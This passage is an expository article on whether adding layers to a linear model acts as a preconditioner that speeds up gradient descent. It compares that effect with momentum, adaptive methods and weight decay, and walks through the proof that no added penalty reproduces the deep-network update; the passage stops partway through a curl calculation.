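# Does adding layers to a linear model speed up gradient descent, and can explicit regularisation do the same?

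## Gradient descent, preconditioning and linear networks

A linear model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W to produce a prediction Wx. Training adjusts W until the predictions fit a set of examples. A linear network replaces W with a product of several matrices, so its prediction is W_N ... W_1 x. Since a product of matrices is itself a matrix, the network can compute nothing that a single matrix could not. However, Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) argue in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* that the extra layers change the path that training takes, and that on some problems the new path is faster.

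### Gradient descent and the limit on its step

A loss L(w) measures how badly a model with weights w fits the examples. Its gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeats one step:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

A larger learning rate η moves the weights further per step, but the curvature of the loss limits how large η can be. Consider the loss ½cw², where w is a single weight, c is the curvature and the minimum is at zero. The gradient is cw, so each step multiplies w by 1 − ηc. If ηc is below 1, w shrinks smoothly towards zero. If ηc is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. If ηc is above 2, each step ends farther from the minimum than it started. Gradient descent therefore converges only if η is below 2/c.

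With many weights, the curvature of the loss differs between directions. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along its eigenvectors, and the largest eigenvalue sets the limit on the learning rate η for every direction. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1, so the limit is 0.1. Gradient descent converges at η = 0.09. At η = 0.11 it diverges along the steep direction, though it still converges along the shallow one.

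A more lopsided case shows what this costs. Let the loss be

L(u, v) = 50(u − 1)² + ½(v − 1)²

with curvature 100 in u and 1 in v. Linear regression on two uncorrelated inputs produces a loss like this when one input is typically ten times as large as the other. The largest stable step is 0.02. At η = 0.01 the steep coordinate u reaches its target in one step, while v keeps 99% of its error at each step and needs about 460 steps to cut that error to a hundredth. The best fixed step is 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest curvatures, as Goh derives in *Why Momentum Really Works*, an interactive article on the subject. Here that is 2/101, and it multiplies both errors by 99/101 in size at each step, which still means some 230 steps. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, 100 in this case, is the condition number, and a problem with a large one is ill-conditioned.

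A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of other losses changes with the weights, so a learning rate that works well at one point in training may be too large or needlessly small at another.

### Preconditioners, momentum and penalties

The obvious remedy is to give each direction a step of its own. A preconditioner is a positive semidefinite matrix P that multiplies the gradient before the step:

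w ← w − η P ∇L(w)

Because P is positive semidefinite, a small enough step never increases the loss. In the example, a diagonal P with entries 1/100 and 1 evens out the two curvatures, and gradient descent with η = 1 then reaches the minimum in a single step. In practice, however, the curvatures are not known in advance. Newton's method computes them from second derivatives, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Methods that need less computation use only gradients.

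A change of variables also introduces a preconditioner. If w = Sz for some fixed matrix S, the gradient with respect to z is S^T ∇L(w), so a gradient descent step on z changes w by −η SS^T ∇L(w). This is preconditioned gradient descent on w with P = SS^T. A linear network also changes variables, but it multiplies the new variables together, so the matrix corresponding to P changes with the weights.

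Three standard methods serve as yardsticks for any claim of faster training.

- Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, which fades by a constant factor at each step, and moves the weights along that sum; with the best settings its rate depends on the square root of the condition number, which in the example means about ten times as much progress per step in the long run.
- AdaGrad, which Duchi, Hazan and Singer introduced in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, so that weights attached to rarely seen features take larger steps.
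- Adam, from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, moves along a running average of the gradient and divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so it joins momentum to per-weight scaling.

Adam and the usual form of AdaGrad both amount to diagonal preconditioners computed from the gradients so far, with no direct dependence on the current weights.

An added penalty works differently. It is a function R(w) that joins the loss, so that gradient descent follows ∇L(w) + ∇R(w). The commonest example is R(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖², half of λ times the sum of the squared weights. Its gradient is λw, and the step becomes

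w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∇L(w)

so every weight shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step before the loss has its effect. Hence the name weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter, in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), proved that shrinking the weights and adding the penalty give identical steps under stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. They also showed that the two come apart under adaptive methods such as Adam, because the per-weight scaling then acts on the penalty's gradient as well.

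A penalty can speed up training, but it does so by changing the problem. With λ = 10, the curvatures in the example become 110 and 11, and the condition number falls from 100 to 10. The minimum also moves, from u = v = 1 to about u = 0.91 and v = 0.09. An invertible preconditioner P leaves the minimum where it was, because P∇L(w) is zero exactly where ∇L(w) is zero. Much of the dispute over depth concerns whether adding a term to the gradient, as a penalty does, can ever imitate multiplying the gradient by a preconditioner.

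### Linear networks

A linear network of depth N has weight matrices W_1, ..., W_N with no nonlinear function between them. Their product, W = W_N ... W_1, is the end-to-end matrix. When N = 1, the network is the plain linear model, and gradient descent updates W directly. The network can represent every linear map from input to output if each hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the two. For a model with a single output, hidden layers of width 1 are therefore enough, and each added layer then adds only one parameter.

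The loss of the network is the loss of the plain model evaluated at the product:

L^N(W_1, ..., W_N) = L^1(W_N ... W_1)

A linear model and its deeper version can reach the same loss values, including the same minimum, which is why Arora and colleagues chose to study linear networks. In ordinary neural networks, which have a nonlinear function between layers, an extra layer usually enlarges the set of functions the network can represent. If the deeper network then reaches a given loss sooner, we can't tell whether it trained better or simply had better functions available. Extra layers don't enlarge this set in a linear network, so any difference in speed comes from how gradient descent moves through the new variables.

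Those variables make the problem look harder. The plain model's loss is convex for the usual choices, such as squared error, so it has no false minima. Convexity means that the loss midway between two settings of the weights is never above the average of the losses at the two ends. The network's loss is not convex. With two scalar layers a and b and a target of 1, the loss ½(ba − 1)² is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but ½ at their midpoint, a = b = 0. Cohen and Razin (2024) give a general argument in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*. The gradient for each layer contains all the other layers as factors, so it vanishes when every layer is zero. In a convex function, a point with zero gradient is a global minimum, so the network's loss can be convex only if the zero map is the best possible predictor.

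Gradient descent on the layers can therefore stall near zero, which does not happen with the plain model. Under standard optimisation theory, adding layers looks like a bad choice, and this is a good part of why the 2018 claim surprised people.

### Gradient flow and balanced layers

Products of matrices make the discrete steps awkward to analyse, because changing all the layers at once produces cross terms in η², η³ and so on. Theorists usually remove them by letting the steps become infinitely small. Gradient descent then turns into gradient flow, a differential equation in which each layer moves continuously down its own gradient:

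dW_j/dt = −∂L^N/∂W_j

A linear model with two scalar layers a and b has overall weight w = ba. If g is the slope of the plain model's loss at w, then da/dt = −bg and db/dt = −ag, so the product rule gives dw/dt = −(a² + b²)g. The plain model would have dw/dt = −g, so the second layer multiplies the speed by a² + b². The splits a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both give w = 1 and the same predictions, but their speed factors are 2 and about 100. The rate of change of w therefore depends on the split as well as on w.

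The notion of balanced layers fills this gap. Layers are balanced when

W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^T

for each neighbouring pair, which for scalar layers means a² = b². Balanced neighbours have the same nonzero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes), and the axes of one line up with those of the next. The end-to-end matrix then fixes everything about the layers that matters for its own motion.

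What makes the condition useful is that gradient flow preserves it, and the proof is short. Write G for the gradient of the plain loss at W. The chain rule gives

dW_j/dt = −(W_N ... W_{j+1})^T G (W_{j−1} ... W_1)^T

Multiply this on the right by W_j^T, and multiply the matching equation for layer j+1 on the left by W_{j+1}^T. Both results equal −(W_N ... W_{j+1})^T G (W_j ... W_1)^T, so

W_{j+1}^T (dW_{j+1}/dt) = (dW_j/dt) W_j^T

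Adding each side to its own transpose gives the time derivative of W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} on the left and that of W_j W_j^T on the right. These derivatives are equal, so the difference W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} − W_j W_j^T stays constant, and layers that start balanced stay balanced.

The data and the loss enter this argument only through G, which cancels, so the law holds for any differentiable loss. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), proved that the architecture guarantees no independent conserved quantities beyond the known laws of this kind. Du, Hu and Lee, in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018), showed that the law also holds in nonlinear networks, wherever two consecutive layers have no nonlinearity between them.

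Assuming exact balance at the start is a mild idealisation. Practitioners usually initialise weights near zero. If two scalar layers begin at around 0.01, their squares differ by at most about 0.0001, and under gradient flow that difference stays constant while the layers grow to around 1. Square layers that all start as the identity matrix are balanced exactly. With weight decay, the equations of Arora and colleagues show that any initial imbalance fades exponentially. With momentum, the short proof above no longer applies, and the conserved quantities that Marcotte and colleagues derive in *Keep the Momentum* (2024) involve the layers' velocities as well as the layers themselves.

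Real training takes finite steps, so the imbalance between layers changes slightly. For two scalar layers, one step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance b² − a² by exactly 1 − η²g². With ηg = 0.1 the imbalance shrinks by 1% per step, so finite steps push the layers towards balance here. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, found the same tendency for two scalar factors at the edge of stability, where the curvature has reached 2/η and the weights oscillate without diverging. The oscillations shrink the imbalance, but some of it can remain once they die out.

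In general, gradient flow also stops approximating gradient descent well at the edge of stability. According to *Rod Flow* (2026), the flow tracks the discrete steps accurately while the largest curvature stays below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found that in ordinary nonlinear networks, the largest curvature tends to climb to that value and then hover there. When they trained a convolutional image classifier by gradient flow, its largest curvature rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. The largest stable learning rate at the first step would therefore have been about 350 times too large at the peak.

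Gradient flow also has no largest stable step, a limitation that matters more here than the previous one. Multiplying the loss by ten makes the flow run ten times faster. Gradient descent gains nothing from this, because the curvature also rises tenfold and the largest stable step falls to a tenth. A factor such as a² + b² in the equation for w is therefore not enough to show a speed-up, since it may only act as a larger learning rate, which gradient descent on the plain model could also have used.

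### Three questions about depth

Depth changes the updates even in the scalar case. For balanced layers, Arora and colleagues showed that the change is exactly a preconditioner that depends only on the current end-to-end matrix and the depth N.

Whether the change speeds up training is a question about finite steps, and the answer depends on each model's learning rate, the loss and the data. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli concluded in 2013 that, for the square loss, extra layers slow training modestly.

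If the benefit of depth is a certain update to W, we might be able to get the same update from the plain model, either by adding a penalty to the loss or by writing the preconditioner into the algorithm by hand. Arora and colleagues prove that penalties fail, but their proof does not rule out the hand-written preconditioner.

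## The view that depth acts as an accelerating preconditioner

Arora and colleagues start with the smallest layer one can add to a linear model, a single number. They take linear regression with an ℓ_p loss, the average over the examples of (1/p)(x^T w − y)^p, and replace the weight vector w with a vector w_1 times a scalar w_2.

### One extra number

Write g for the gradient of the loss at w = w_1 w_2. By the chain rule, the gradient is w_2 g for the vector and w_1^T g for the scalar. One step of gradient descent on both turns the product into

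(w_1 − η w_2 g)(w_2 − η w_1^T g)

Multiplying this out and dropping the term in η², which is tiny when the learning rate is small, gives

w ← w − η w_2² g − η (w_1^T g) w_1

Since w_1 = w/w_2, the last term is a multiple of w itself, and the step takes the form

w ← w − ρ g − γ w, where ρ = η w_2² and γ = η (w_1^T g)/w_2

The number ρ is a learning rate that changes during training as w_2 changes. The term γw explains the comparison with momentum. If training starts near zero, w is roughly the sum of all the steps so far. Each step combined a gradient with a multiple of an earlier w, which was itself a sum of gradients. So w is a weighted sum of past gradients, and subtracting γw includes them in the current step, much as momentum does. As long as a larger w lowers the loss, γ is negative, and subtracting γw lengthens w along its current direction.

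How strong the two effects are depends on how the start splits w between the vector and the scalar, which the conserved difference c = w_2² − ‖w_1‖² records. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, use this to write the preconditioner exactly, for any start with a nonzero scalar, in terms of c and the current w:

P = w_2² I + ww^T/w_2², where w_2² = ½(c + √(c² + 4‖w‖²))

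When w has length 1 and the layers are balanced (c = 0), P multiplies the part of the gradient along w by 2 and the part at right angles to w by 1. With c = 3 the factors are 3.61 and 3.30, which is nearly plain gradient descent with a larger learning rate. With c = −3 they are 3.61 and 0.30, so w moves almost entirely along its own line. An unbalanced start can therefore weaken or exaggerate the extra layer's preconditioning effect.

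### The update for any depth

Recall that under gradient flow each layer moves by

dW_j/dt = −(W_N ... W_{j+1})^T G (W_{j−1} ... W_1)^T

where G is the gradient of the plain loss at the end-to-end matrix W. The product rule says that W changes by the sum of N terms, one for each layer that moves while the others stay put:

dW/dt = Σ_j (W_N ... W_{j+1}) (dW_j/dt) (W_{j−1} ... W_1)

Putting the first equation into the second gives

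dW/dt = −Σ_j A_j G B_j

A_j = (W_N ... W_{j+1})(W_N ... W_{j+1})^T

B_j = (W_{j−1} ... W_1)^T (W_{j−1} ... W_1)

with the identity matrix wherever a product has no factors. This holds from any start, but A_j and B_j still involve the separate layers. Balance removes them.

The tool for this is the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as USV^T. Here U and V are orthogonal matrices, whose columns are the left and right singular vectors, and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Cohen and Razin give a short version of the proof for square layers. Decompose the first layer as W_1 = U_1 S U_0^T. Balance requires W_2^T W_2 = W_1 W_1^T, and the right-hand side is U_1 S² U_1^T. The second layer must then have the same singular values as the first, and its right singular vectors must match the first layer's left ones, so W_2 = U_2 S U_1^T. Repeating the argument up the network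 gives

W_j = U_j S U_{j−1}^T

for every layer, always with the same S.

When these layers multiply, each U_j^T meets its own U_j and the two cancel. The whole product is W = U_N S^N U_0^T, and the part above layer j is U_N S^{N−j} U_j^T. It follows that A_j = U_N S^{2(N−j)} U_N^T, while WW^T = U_N S^{2N} U_N^T. These two matrices have the same eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues of A_j are those of WW^T raised to the power (N−j)/N. A fractional power of a positive semidefinite matrix means exactly this: keep the eigenvectors and raise the eigenvalues to the power. So A_j = (WW^T)^{(N−j)/N}, and in the same way B_j = (W^T W)^{(j−1)/N}. The result is

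dW/dt = −Σ_j (WW^T)^{(N−j)/N} G (W^T W)^{(j−1)/N}

with j running from 1 to N. The corresponding step of gradient descent, with small η, is

W ← W − η Σ_j (WW^T)^{(N−j)/N} G (W^T W)^{(j−1)/N}

This is the end-to-end update rule. For N = 1 both exponents are zero, so the gradient G is unchanged. For N = 2 the gradient becomes (WW^T)^{1/2} G + G (W^T W)^{1/2}. The 2018 proof also covers weight decay and layers of unequal shape. If every layer has weight decay with coefficient λ, the decay shrinks the end-to-end matrix at rate Nλ.

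The hidden widths do not appear in the rule because the only matrices that belong to the hidden layers, U_1, ..., U_{N−1}, all cancel. Extra hidden units in a balanced network only add singular values of zero, which contribute nothing to the product. Under these assumptions, the depth N is the only part of the architecture that affects the path of W, unless a hidden layer is so narrow that it limits the rank of W. With a single output, hidden layers of width 1 are enough, so the extra layers add almost no computation.

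The derivation assumes tiny steps and exact balance, and real training has neither. Arora and colleagues tested whether this matters on a gas-sensor dataset with 2,565 examples of 128 features each, where the task is to predict a single number. They trained networks of depth 2 and 3 by ordinary gradient descent, starting from random weights with standard deviation 0.01, and compared each with a single-layer model trained using the end-to-end rule for the same depth N. The loss curves nearly coincided under both square loss and ℓ_4 loss, and hidden layers of width 1 and width 100 gave similar curves. The deeper networks also converged faster, but Arora and colleagues do not count this as evidence that depth speeds up training, because every model used the same learning rate of 0.001.

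### Which directions get larger steps

To see the rule as a preconditioner, list the entries of W in one long vector. The rule then multiplies the corresponding list of entries of G by a matrix P that depends on W. The eigenvectors of P come from the singular vectors of W. Let u_r be a left singular vector with singular value σ_r, and v_q a right singular vector with singular value σ_q. Suppose the gradient happens to be the matrix u_r v_q^T. In term j of the rule, the power of WW^T multiplies u_r by σ_r^{2(N−j)/N}, and the power of W^T W multiplies v_q^T by σ_q^{2(j−1)/N}. The gradient keeps its direction and grows or shrinks by the eigenvalue

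Σ_j σ_r^{2(N−j)/N} σ_q^{2(j−1)/N}

Eigenvalues of this form are never negative, so P is positive semidefinite. When r = q, all N terms are equal and sum to Nσ_r^{2−2/N}.

Suppose W is a 2×2 matrix with singular values 8 and 1. The factors by which the rule multiplies each part of the gradient are then:

| Part of the gradient | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong left, strong right singular vector | 1 | 16 | 48 |
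| One strong, one weak | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| Weak left, weak right singular vector | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The plain model scales the gradient equally in every direction. Two layers scale it 8 times as much in the strong direction as in the weak one, and three layers 16 times as much. For N layers the ratio is (σ_1/σ_2)^{2−2/N}, which approaches (σ_1/σ_2)^2 as N grows. As a direction grows, its steps get larger, so it grows even faster if the gradient still points that way.

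If σ_r and σ_q are both zero and N is at least 2, the eigenvalue is also zero. An exactly balanced network cannot move W in such a direction, so training never raises the rank of W. In *Learning deep linear neural networks*, Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019) describe the motion of W as a flow on the set of matrices of one fixed rank. Random initialisation avoids the zero-eigenvalue case because the singular values start out small but not zero, though the first steps in the weakest directions are still very small.

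The end-to-end rule depends on where the origin is, which Arora and colleagues acknowledge is odd for an optimiser. If we shift the loss function and the starting point by the same amount, plain gradient descent makes exactly the same moves, but the end-to-end rule does not. They argue that practitioners start training near zero, so the current W records the total movement so far. By favouring strong directions of W, the rule then favours directions in which training has already moved. This argument depends on the starting point. If every layer begins as the identity matrix, the rule still applies, but the initial W is the identity and does not reflect any past movement.

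### A single output

The rule becomes much simpler when the model predicts one number, so that W is a row vector w. WW^T is then a scalar, ‖w‖², while W^T W is a matrix whose only nonzero eigenvalue is ‖w‖², with its eigenvector along w. Any positive power of W^T W therefore projects the gradient onto the line of w and rescales it. The term j = 1 has power zero on that side, so it leaves the direction of g alone and multiplies it by ‖w‖^{2−2/N}. Each of the other N − 1 terms projects g onto w and multiplies the result by the same factor. Adding them up gives

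w ← w − η ‖w‖^{2−2/N} (g + (N−1) proj_w g)

where proj_w g is the part of g that lies along w.

With N = 3, w = (8, 0) and g = (1, 1), the factor ‖w‖^{4/3} is 16. The projection of g on w is (1, 0), so the bracket is (1, 1) + 2(1, 0) = (3, 1), and multiplying by 16 turns the gradient (1, 1) into (48, 16). At w = (0.001, 0), with the same g, the bracket is still (3, 1) but the factor is 0.0001, so the gradient becomes (0.0003, 0.0001).

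Depth has two separate effects here. It multiplies the gradient's component along w by N relative to the rest, which gives the 3 to 1 ratio in both cases. It also scales the whole step according to the length of w, so the step at w = (8, 0) is 160,000 times the step at w = (0.001, 0). Arora and colleagues call the second effect an adaptive learning rate, which increases as training moves away from its start. AdaGrad, which they also compare with depth, does the opposite, shrinking its steps for a weight as that weight's gradients accumulate.

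The small steps near zero slow the start of training. In *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) calculate how long gradient flow on the square loss takes to move away from zero when every layer starts at a small scale α. The plain model takes a time of order 1, two layers take order log(1/α), and N ≥ 3 layers take order α^{−(N−2)}. At α = 0.01, these times are about 5, 100 and 10,000 for N = 2, 3 and 4, up to constant factors. A larger learning rate can make up for part of the delay, but only if that rate is still stable once w has grown.

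Watanabe and colleagues also show that when the layers are only nearly balanced, the preconditioner in the single-output rule has a relative error of order ε/‖w‖^{2/N}, where ε measures the largest imbalance between neighbouring layers. Gradient flow keeps the imbalance fixed, so the rule is least accurate at the start of training and improves as w grows.

### Why an ℓ_4 loss can benefit

None of this proves that training gets faster. A larger step along w helps only if the plain model could not safely have taken it. Arora and colleagues make the case with a regression problem that has two examples. The inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the labels are y_1 and y_2, and y_1 is much larger than y_2. Call the two weights a and b. With the ℓ_4 loss, each weight has its own separate term:

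L(a, b) = ¼(a − y_1)⁴ + ¼(b − y_2)⁴

One step of gradient descent on the plain model multiplies the error a − y_1 by 1 − η(a − y_1)². Starting from a = 0, the error grows if η exceeds 2/y_1². So the large label y_1 limits the learning rate for both weights, although b could safely use a much larger one.

With y_1 = 10 and y_2 = 1, the limit is 0.02. At η = 0.01, the first step moves a exactly to its target. The error in b starts at 1 and shrinks by only 1% in that step, then by a smaller percentage in each later step. The plain model needs about 5,000 steps to cut the error in b to 0.1.

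If a balanced two-layer network replaces the plain model, N = 2 and the factor on every step is ‖w‖. While a is the only large weight, a step multiplies its error by about 1 − 2ηa(a − 10)². The product a(a − 10)² is largest at a = 10/3, where it is about 148, so a never overshoots with η = 0.003. This learning rate is lower than the plain model's, and b moves slowly at first. But a climbs from around 0.01 to nearly 10 within a few steps, which brings ‖w‖ to nearly 10 as well. The effective learning rate for b is then about 0.03, three times the plain model's, and b's error falls to 0.1 after about 1,700 steps.

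The larger steps don't throw a off its target, because the curvature of the ℓ_4 loss in a is 3(a − 10)², which vanishes as a approaches 10. So the weight that required a small learning rate stops limiting it by the time the preconditioner has grown. Watanabe and colleagues trace the speed-up to the interaction between the preconditioner, which grows with the weights, and the curvature, which shrinks with the error. The square loss has constant curvature in a, so the stability limit restricts enlarged steps throughout training and the argument doesn't carry over.

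Arora and colleagues describe the gain for b as a factor of y_1^{2−2/N}, which helps if y_1 is above 1. That comparison uses the same learning rate for both models. If each model's learning rate is adapted to the size of the labels, the threefold gain in the example above is the same whenever y_1 is ten times y_2, whatever their absolute size. The gain arises because ‖w‖ is larger after a has converged than it was when a needed small steps. Arora and colleagues also derive a numerical bound on the gain, under special assumptions about the starting weights.

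The plain model is slow here partly because its two weights never influence each other. Arora and colleagues point out that AdaGrad and Adam also treat each weight separately. But those methods give each weight its own step size, so a large gradient in a does not directly limit the step in b the way it does under plain gradient descent.

### How far it resembles momentum

The end-to-end rule keeps no running sum of past gradients, although Arora and colleagues describe its extra movement along w as "a certain type of momentum". The next step depends on the current gradient and the current W, so two runs that reach the same W by different routes take the same next step. Under ordinary (heavy-ball) momentum they generally would not, because their velocities would differ. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, call momentum an "inertial,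 second-order iteration", and they have to track velocities as well as weights to describe a two-layer linear network trained with it.

In the single-output example, suppose w = (8, 0) and the gradient has turned to (0, 1), at right angles to w. The three-layer rule turns this gradient into (0, 16), so the first weight stops changing at once, whereas a heavy-ball method that had been increasing the first weight would keep increasing it for a while. The difference is clearer with the earlier gradient (1, 1). Gradient descent subtracts (48, 16), which moves the first weight back towards zero. Depth multiplies this reversal by 3 relative to the other weight, just as it would have multiplied further growth, while momentum would have slowed the reversal. Depth speeds up movement along the line of w in both directions, so the analogy with momentum holds only while w is still growing.

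The weights on past gradients differ too. In the warm-up model, each step multiplies an old gradient's contribution to w by 1 − γ, which is above 1 while w is growing. Old gradients therefore gain influence over time, whereas their weights in the heavy-ball method shrink.

Having no memory does not rule out a resemblance by itself. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, show that for small steps, heavy-ball momentum with learning rate h and fading factor β stays close to an algorithm without memory: ordinary gradient descent with step h/(1−β) on the modified loss

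L(θ) + (hβ / (2(1−β)²)) ‖∇L(θ)‖²

The added term is a function of the weights θ that penalises large gradients, and Arora and colleagues prove that no added penalty can reproduce the effect of depth. The term also shrinks with the step size h. As h goes to zero with β = 0.9, heavy-ball momentum becomes plain gradient flow at ten times the speed, whereas the preconditioner from depth is fully present in gradient flow.

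For very wide deep linear networks with the square loss, *Understanding Modern Techniques in Optimization* (2021) proves that adding momentum to gradient descent makes convergence depend on the square root of the condition number, at any depth. The guarantee it improves on, for gradient descent without momentum on the same kind of network, depends on the condition number itself. Both results are upper bounds in a special setting, but the improvement between them comes from momentum, not from depth alone.

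Bah and colleagues offer a description that fits better than the comparison with momentum. Steepest descent depends on how distance is measured, and they show that the end-to-end flow of a balanced network is steepest descent under a distance that varies with the current matrix (a Riemannian metric). In the single-output case, a small movement of size d has squared length d²/‖w‖^{2−2/N} at right angles to w, and N times less along w. With N = 3 and ‖w‖ = 8, the squared length is d²/16 at right angles to w and d²/48 along it. The flow moves further in the directions where this length is smaller. This description doesn't involve past gradients, and unlike the comparison with momentum, it doesn't assume a start near zero.

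### The authors' position in 2024

In the 2024 lecture notes, Cohen, who co-wrote the original paper, and Razin keep the preconditioner and the claim of acceleration but word the momentum claim more cautiously. They write that the preconditioner "may be interpreted as promoting movement in directions already taken", and can therefore be seen as inducing "a certain momentum effect".

They also use the spectrum of the preconditioner to prove convergence. They assume that the plain loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some α > 0 in every direction, and that the starting matrix already has a lower loss than every matrix whose smallest singular value is δ or less. The loss never rises under gradient flow, so the smallest singular value stays above δ. That keeps every eigenvalue of the preconditioner above δ^{2−2/N}, and the gap to the minimum shrinks at least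 as fast as exp(−2αδ^{2−2/N} t). For the plain model the same argument gives exp(−2αt). With δ = 0.1 and N = 3, the guaranteed rate for the network is about a twentieth of the plain model's. These rates are only lower limits on speed, so the proof shows that the network reaches the minimum despite its non-convex loss, but not that depth helps.

The acceleration claim is separate, and Cohen and Razin state it informally. It compares how many iterations gradient descent on the plain model and the end-to-end rule need to reach a fixed target, such as a loss within some small distance of its minimum, when each uses its own best fixed step size. The claim is that for any even p from 4 upwards and any factor c, however large, there are ℓ_p regression tasks on which gradient descent from a near-zero start needs more than c times as many iterations as the end-to-end rule.

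The proof sketch generalises the two-weight example. An ℓ_p loss with p > 2 is steep far from its minimum and almost flat near it. Gradient descent starting near zero first descends a steep slope, which requires a small step size, and must then cross a flat valley with the same step size. The end-to-end rule can take equally small steps down the slope and then speed up in the valley, because w has grown by then.

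The claim is that favourable tasks exist, with no indication of how common they are. It also compares gradient descent with the end-to-end rule applied directly to W in finite steps. Gradient descent on the actual layers follows that rule closely only when its steps are small, so the best step size for the rule may be too large for the layered network.

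## The proof that no added penalty gives the same updates

Arora and colleagues prove that, for a single-output network with three or more layers, no penalty added to the plain loss gives the same updates as the end-to-end rule. One might expect such a penalty to exist, because neither the end-to-end rule nor gradient descent on a penalised loss uses past gradients, and the layers themselves follow the gradient of the network's loss. If their product also followed the gradient of some function of W, the right penalty would reproduce the whole effect of depth without any extra layers.

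### The theorem

With a single output, the weights form a vector w. Let g(w) be the gradient of the plain loss L at w. The end-to-end rule moves w against the vector

F(w) = ‖w‖^{2−2/N} (g(w) + (N−1) proj_w g(w))

with F(0) = 0. This defines a vector field, which attaches a vector to every point w. The theorem has three assumptions: N is greater than 2, g is continuous in some neighbourhood of w = 0, and g(0) is not zero. Its conclusion is that no function of w has F as its gradient.

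No penalty R can reproduce the effect of depth, because it would have to satisfy ∇L + ∇R = F. F would then be the gradient of L + R, but F is not the gradient of any function. A different constant learning rate doesn't help, because a constant multiple of a gradient is still a gradient.

The assumptions are weak. For the square loss, g(0) is minus the average of the label times the input, so it is nonzero whenever the labels have some linear relation to the inputs. Without some condition of this kind, the theorem would fail for a constant loss, where F is zero everywhere and so is a gradient. It would also fail for the loss ½‖w‖², whose gradient, w, is zero at w = 0. F is then N‖w‖^{2−2/N} w, which is the gradient of a multiple of ‖w‖^{4−2/N}.

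The model must also have at least two inputs, a condition missing from the theorem. With only one input, the model has a single weight, so F is a continuous function of one number and has an antiderivative.

### The proof

The proof uses line integrals. The line integral of a field along a path adds up, over each small step, the field's component in the direction of travel times the length of the step. If the field is the gradient of a function h, the integral equals the value of h at the end of the path minus its value at the start, just as the height gained on a walk depends only on where the walk begins and ends. The integral along a closed path is then zero, because the path starts and ends at the same point. So to show that F is not a gradient, it is enough to find one closed path on which its integral is not zero.

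Arora and colleagues choose a path shaped like half a ring. Let e be the unit vector in the direction of g(0), and take two radii r < R. The path goes:

- along a straight segment from −Re to −re;
- along a half circle of radius r from −re to re;
- along a straight segment from re to Re;
- along a half circle of radius R back to −Re.

The path avoids the origin so that nobody can blame the result on the special definition F(0) = 0.

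Suppose first that the gradient is the same everywhere and equal to e. On the two segments, w lies along e, so the projection leaves e unchanged and the bracket in F adds up to Ne. The field then points in the direction of travel and has size Nρ^{2−2/N} at distance ρ from the origin. Each segment contributes

(N/(3−2/N)) (R^{3−2/N} − r^{3−2/N})

On the half circles, the direction of travel is at right angles to w, so the projection term contributes nothing. What remains is the factor ‖w‖^{2−2/N}, which is constant on each half circle, times the net progress in the direction e. The small half circle makes progress 2r and contributes 2r^{3−2/N}. The large one goes backwards by 2R and contributes −2R^{3−2/N}. The four pieces add up to

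(2N/(3−2/N) − 2)(R^{3−2/N} − r^{3−2/N})

and the first bracket simplifies to 2(N−1)(N−2)/(3N−2). For N = 3, the segments contribute 18/7 and the half circles −2, in units of R^{7/3} − r^{7/3}, which leaves 4/7. For N = 2, the segments contribute 2 and the half circles −2, so the total is zero.

The mismatch comes from the momentum-like part of the end-to-end rule. Depth multiplies the gradient's component along w by N, which increases the integral on the segments but doesn't change it on the half circles.

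The gradient of a real loss changes with w, so the next step is to control the variation. Write g(w) = ce + ξ(w), where c is the length of g(0) and ξ is the remainder. Since g is continuous, ξ shrinks to zero near the origin. F depends linearly on g, so the integral for the real loss is c times the result above plus a contribution from ξ. The field built from ξ is never larger than N‖w‖^{2−2/N}‖ξ‖, and the whole path is shorter than 2πR. The contribution from ξ is therefore at most

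2πN R^{3−2/N} max‖ξ‖

We choose r so that r^{3−2/N} is half of R^{3−2/N}. The main part of the integral is then c(N−1)(N−2)/(3N−2) times R^{3−2/N}. The part involving ξ contains the same power of R, so which part is larger depends only on how large ξ gets on the path. We can make ξ as small as we like by shrinking R, so for small enough R the main part is larger and the integral is positive. For N = 3, the integral is positive once the gradient varies by less than about 1.5% of its value at the origin.

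The argument works in any neighbourhood of the origin, however small, so a penalty can't reproduce the effect of depth even near zero, where training usually starts.

### A shorter check

The curl shows more quickly where the factor (N−1)(N−2) comes from, though this calculation is not in the 2018 paper. If a smooth two-dimensional field F is the gradient of some function, then ∂F_2/∂w_1 and ∂F_1/∂w_2 both equal that function's mixed second derivative. Their difference, the curl, is then zero, so a field with nonzero curl is not a gradient.

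Take a constant gradient g = (1, 0). The two components of the field are

F_1 = ‖w‖^{2−2/N} + (N−1)‖w‖^{−2/N} w_1²

F_2 = (N−1)‖w‖^{−2/N} w_1 w_2

Differentiating gives

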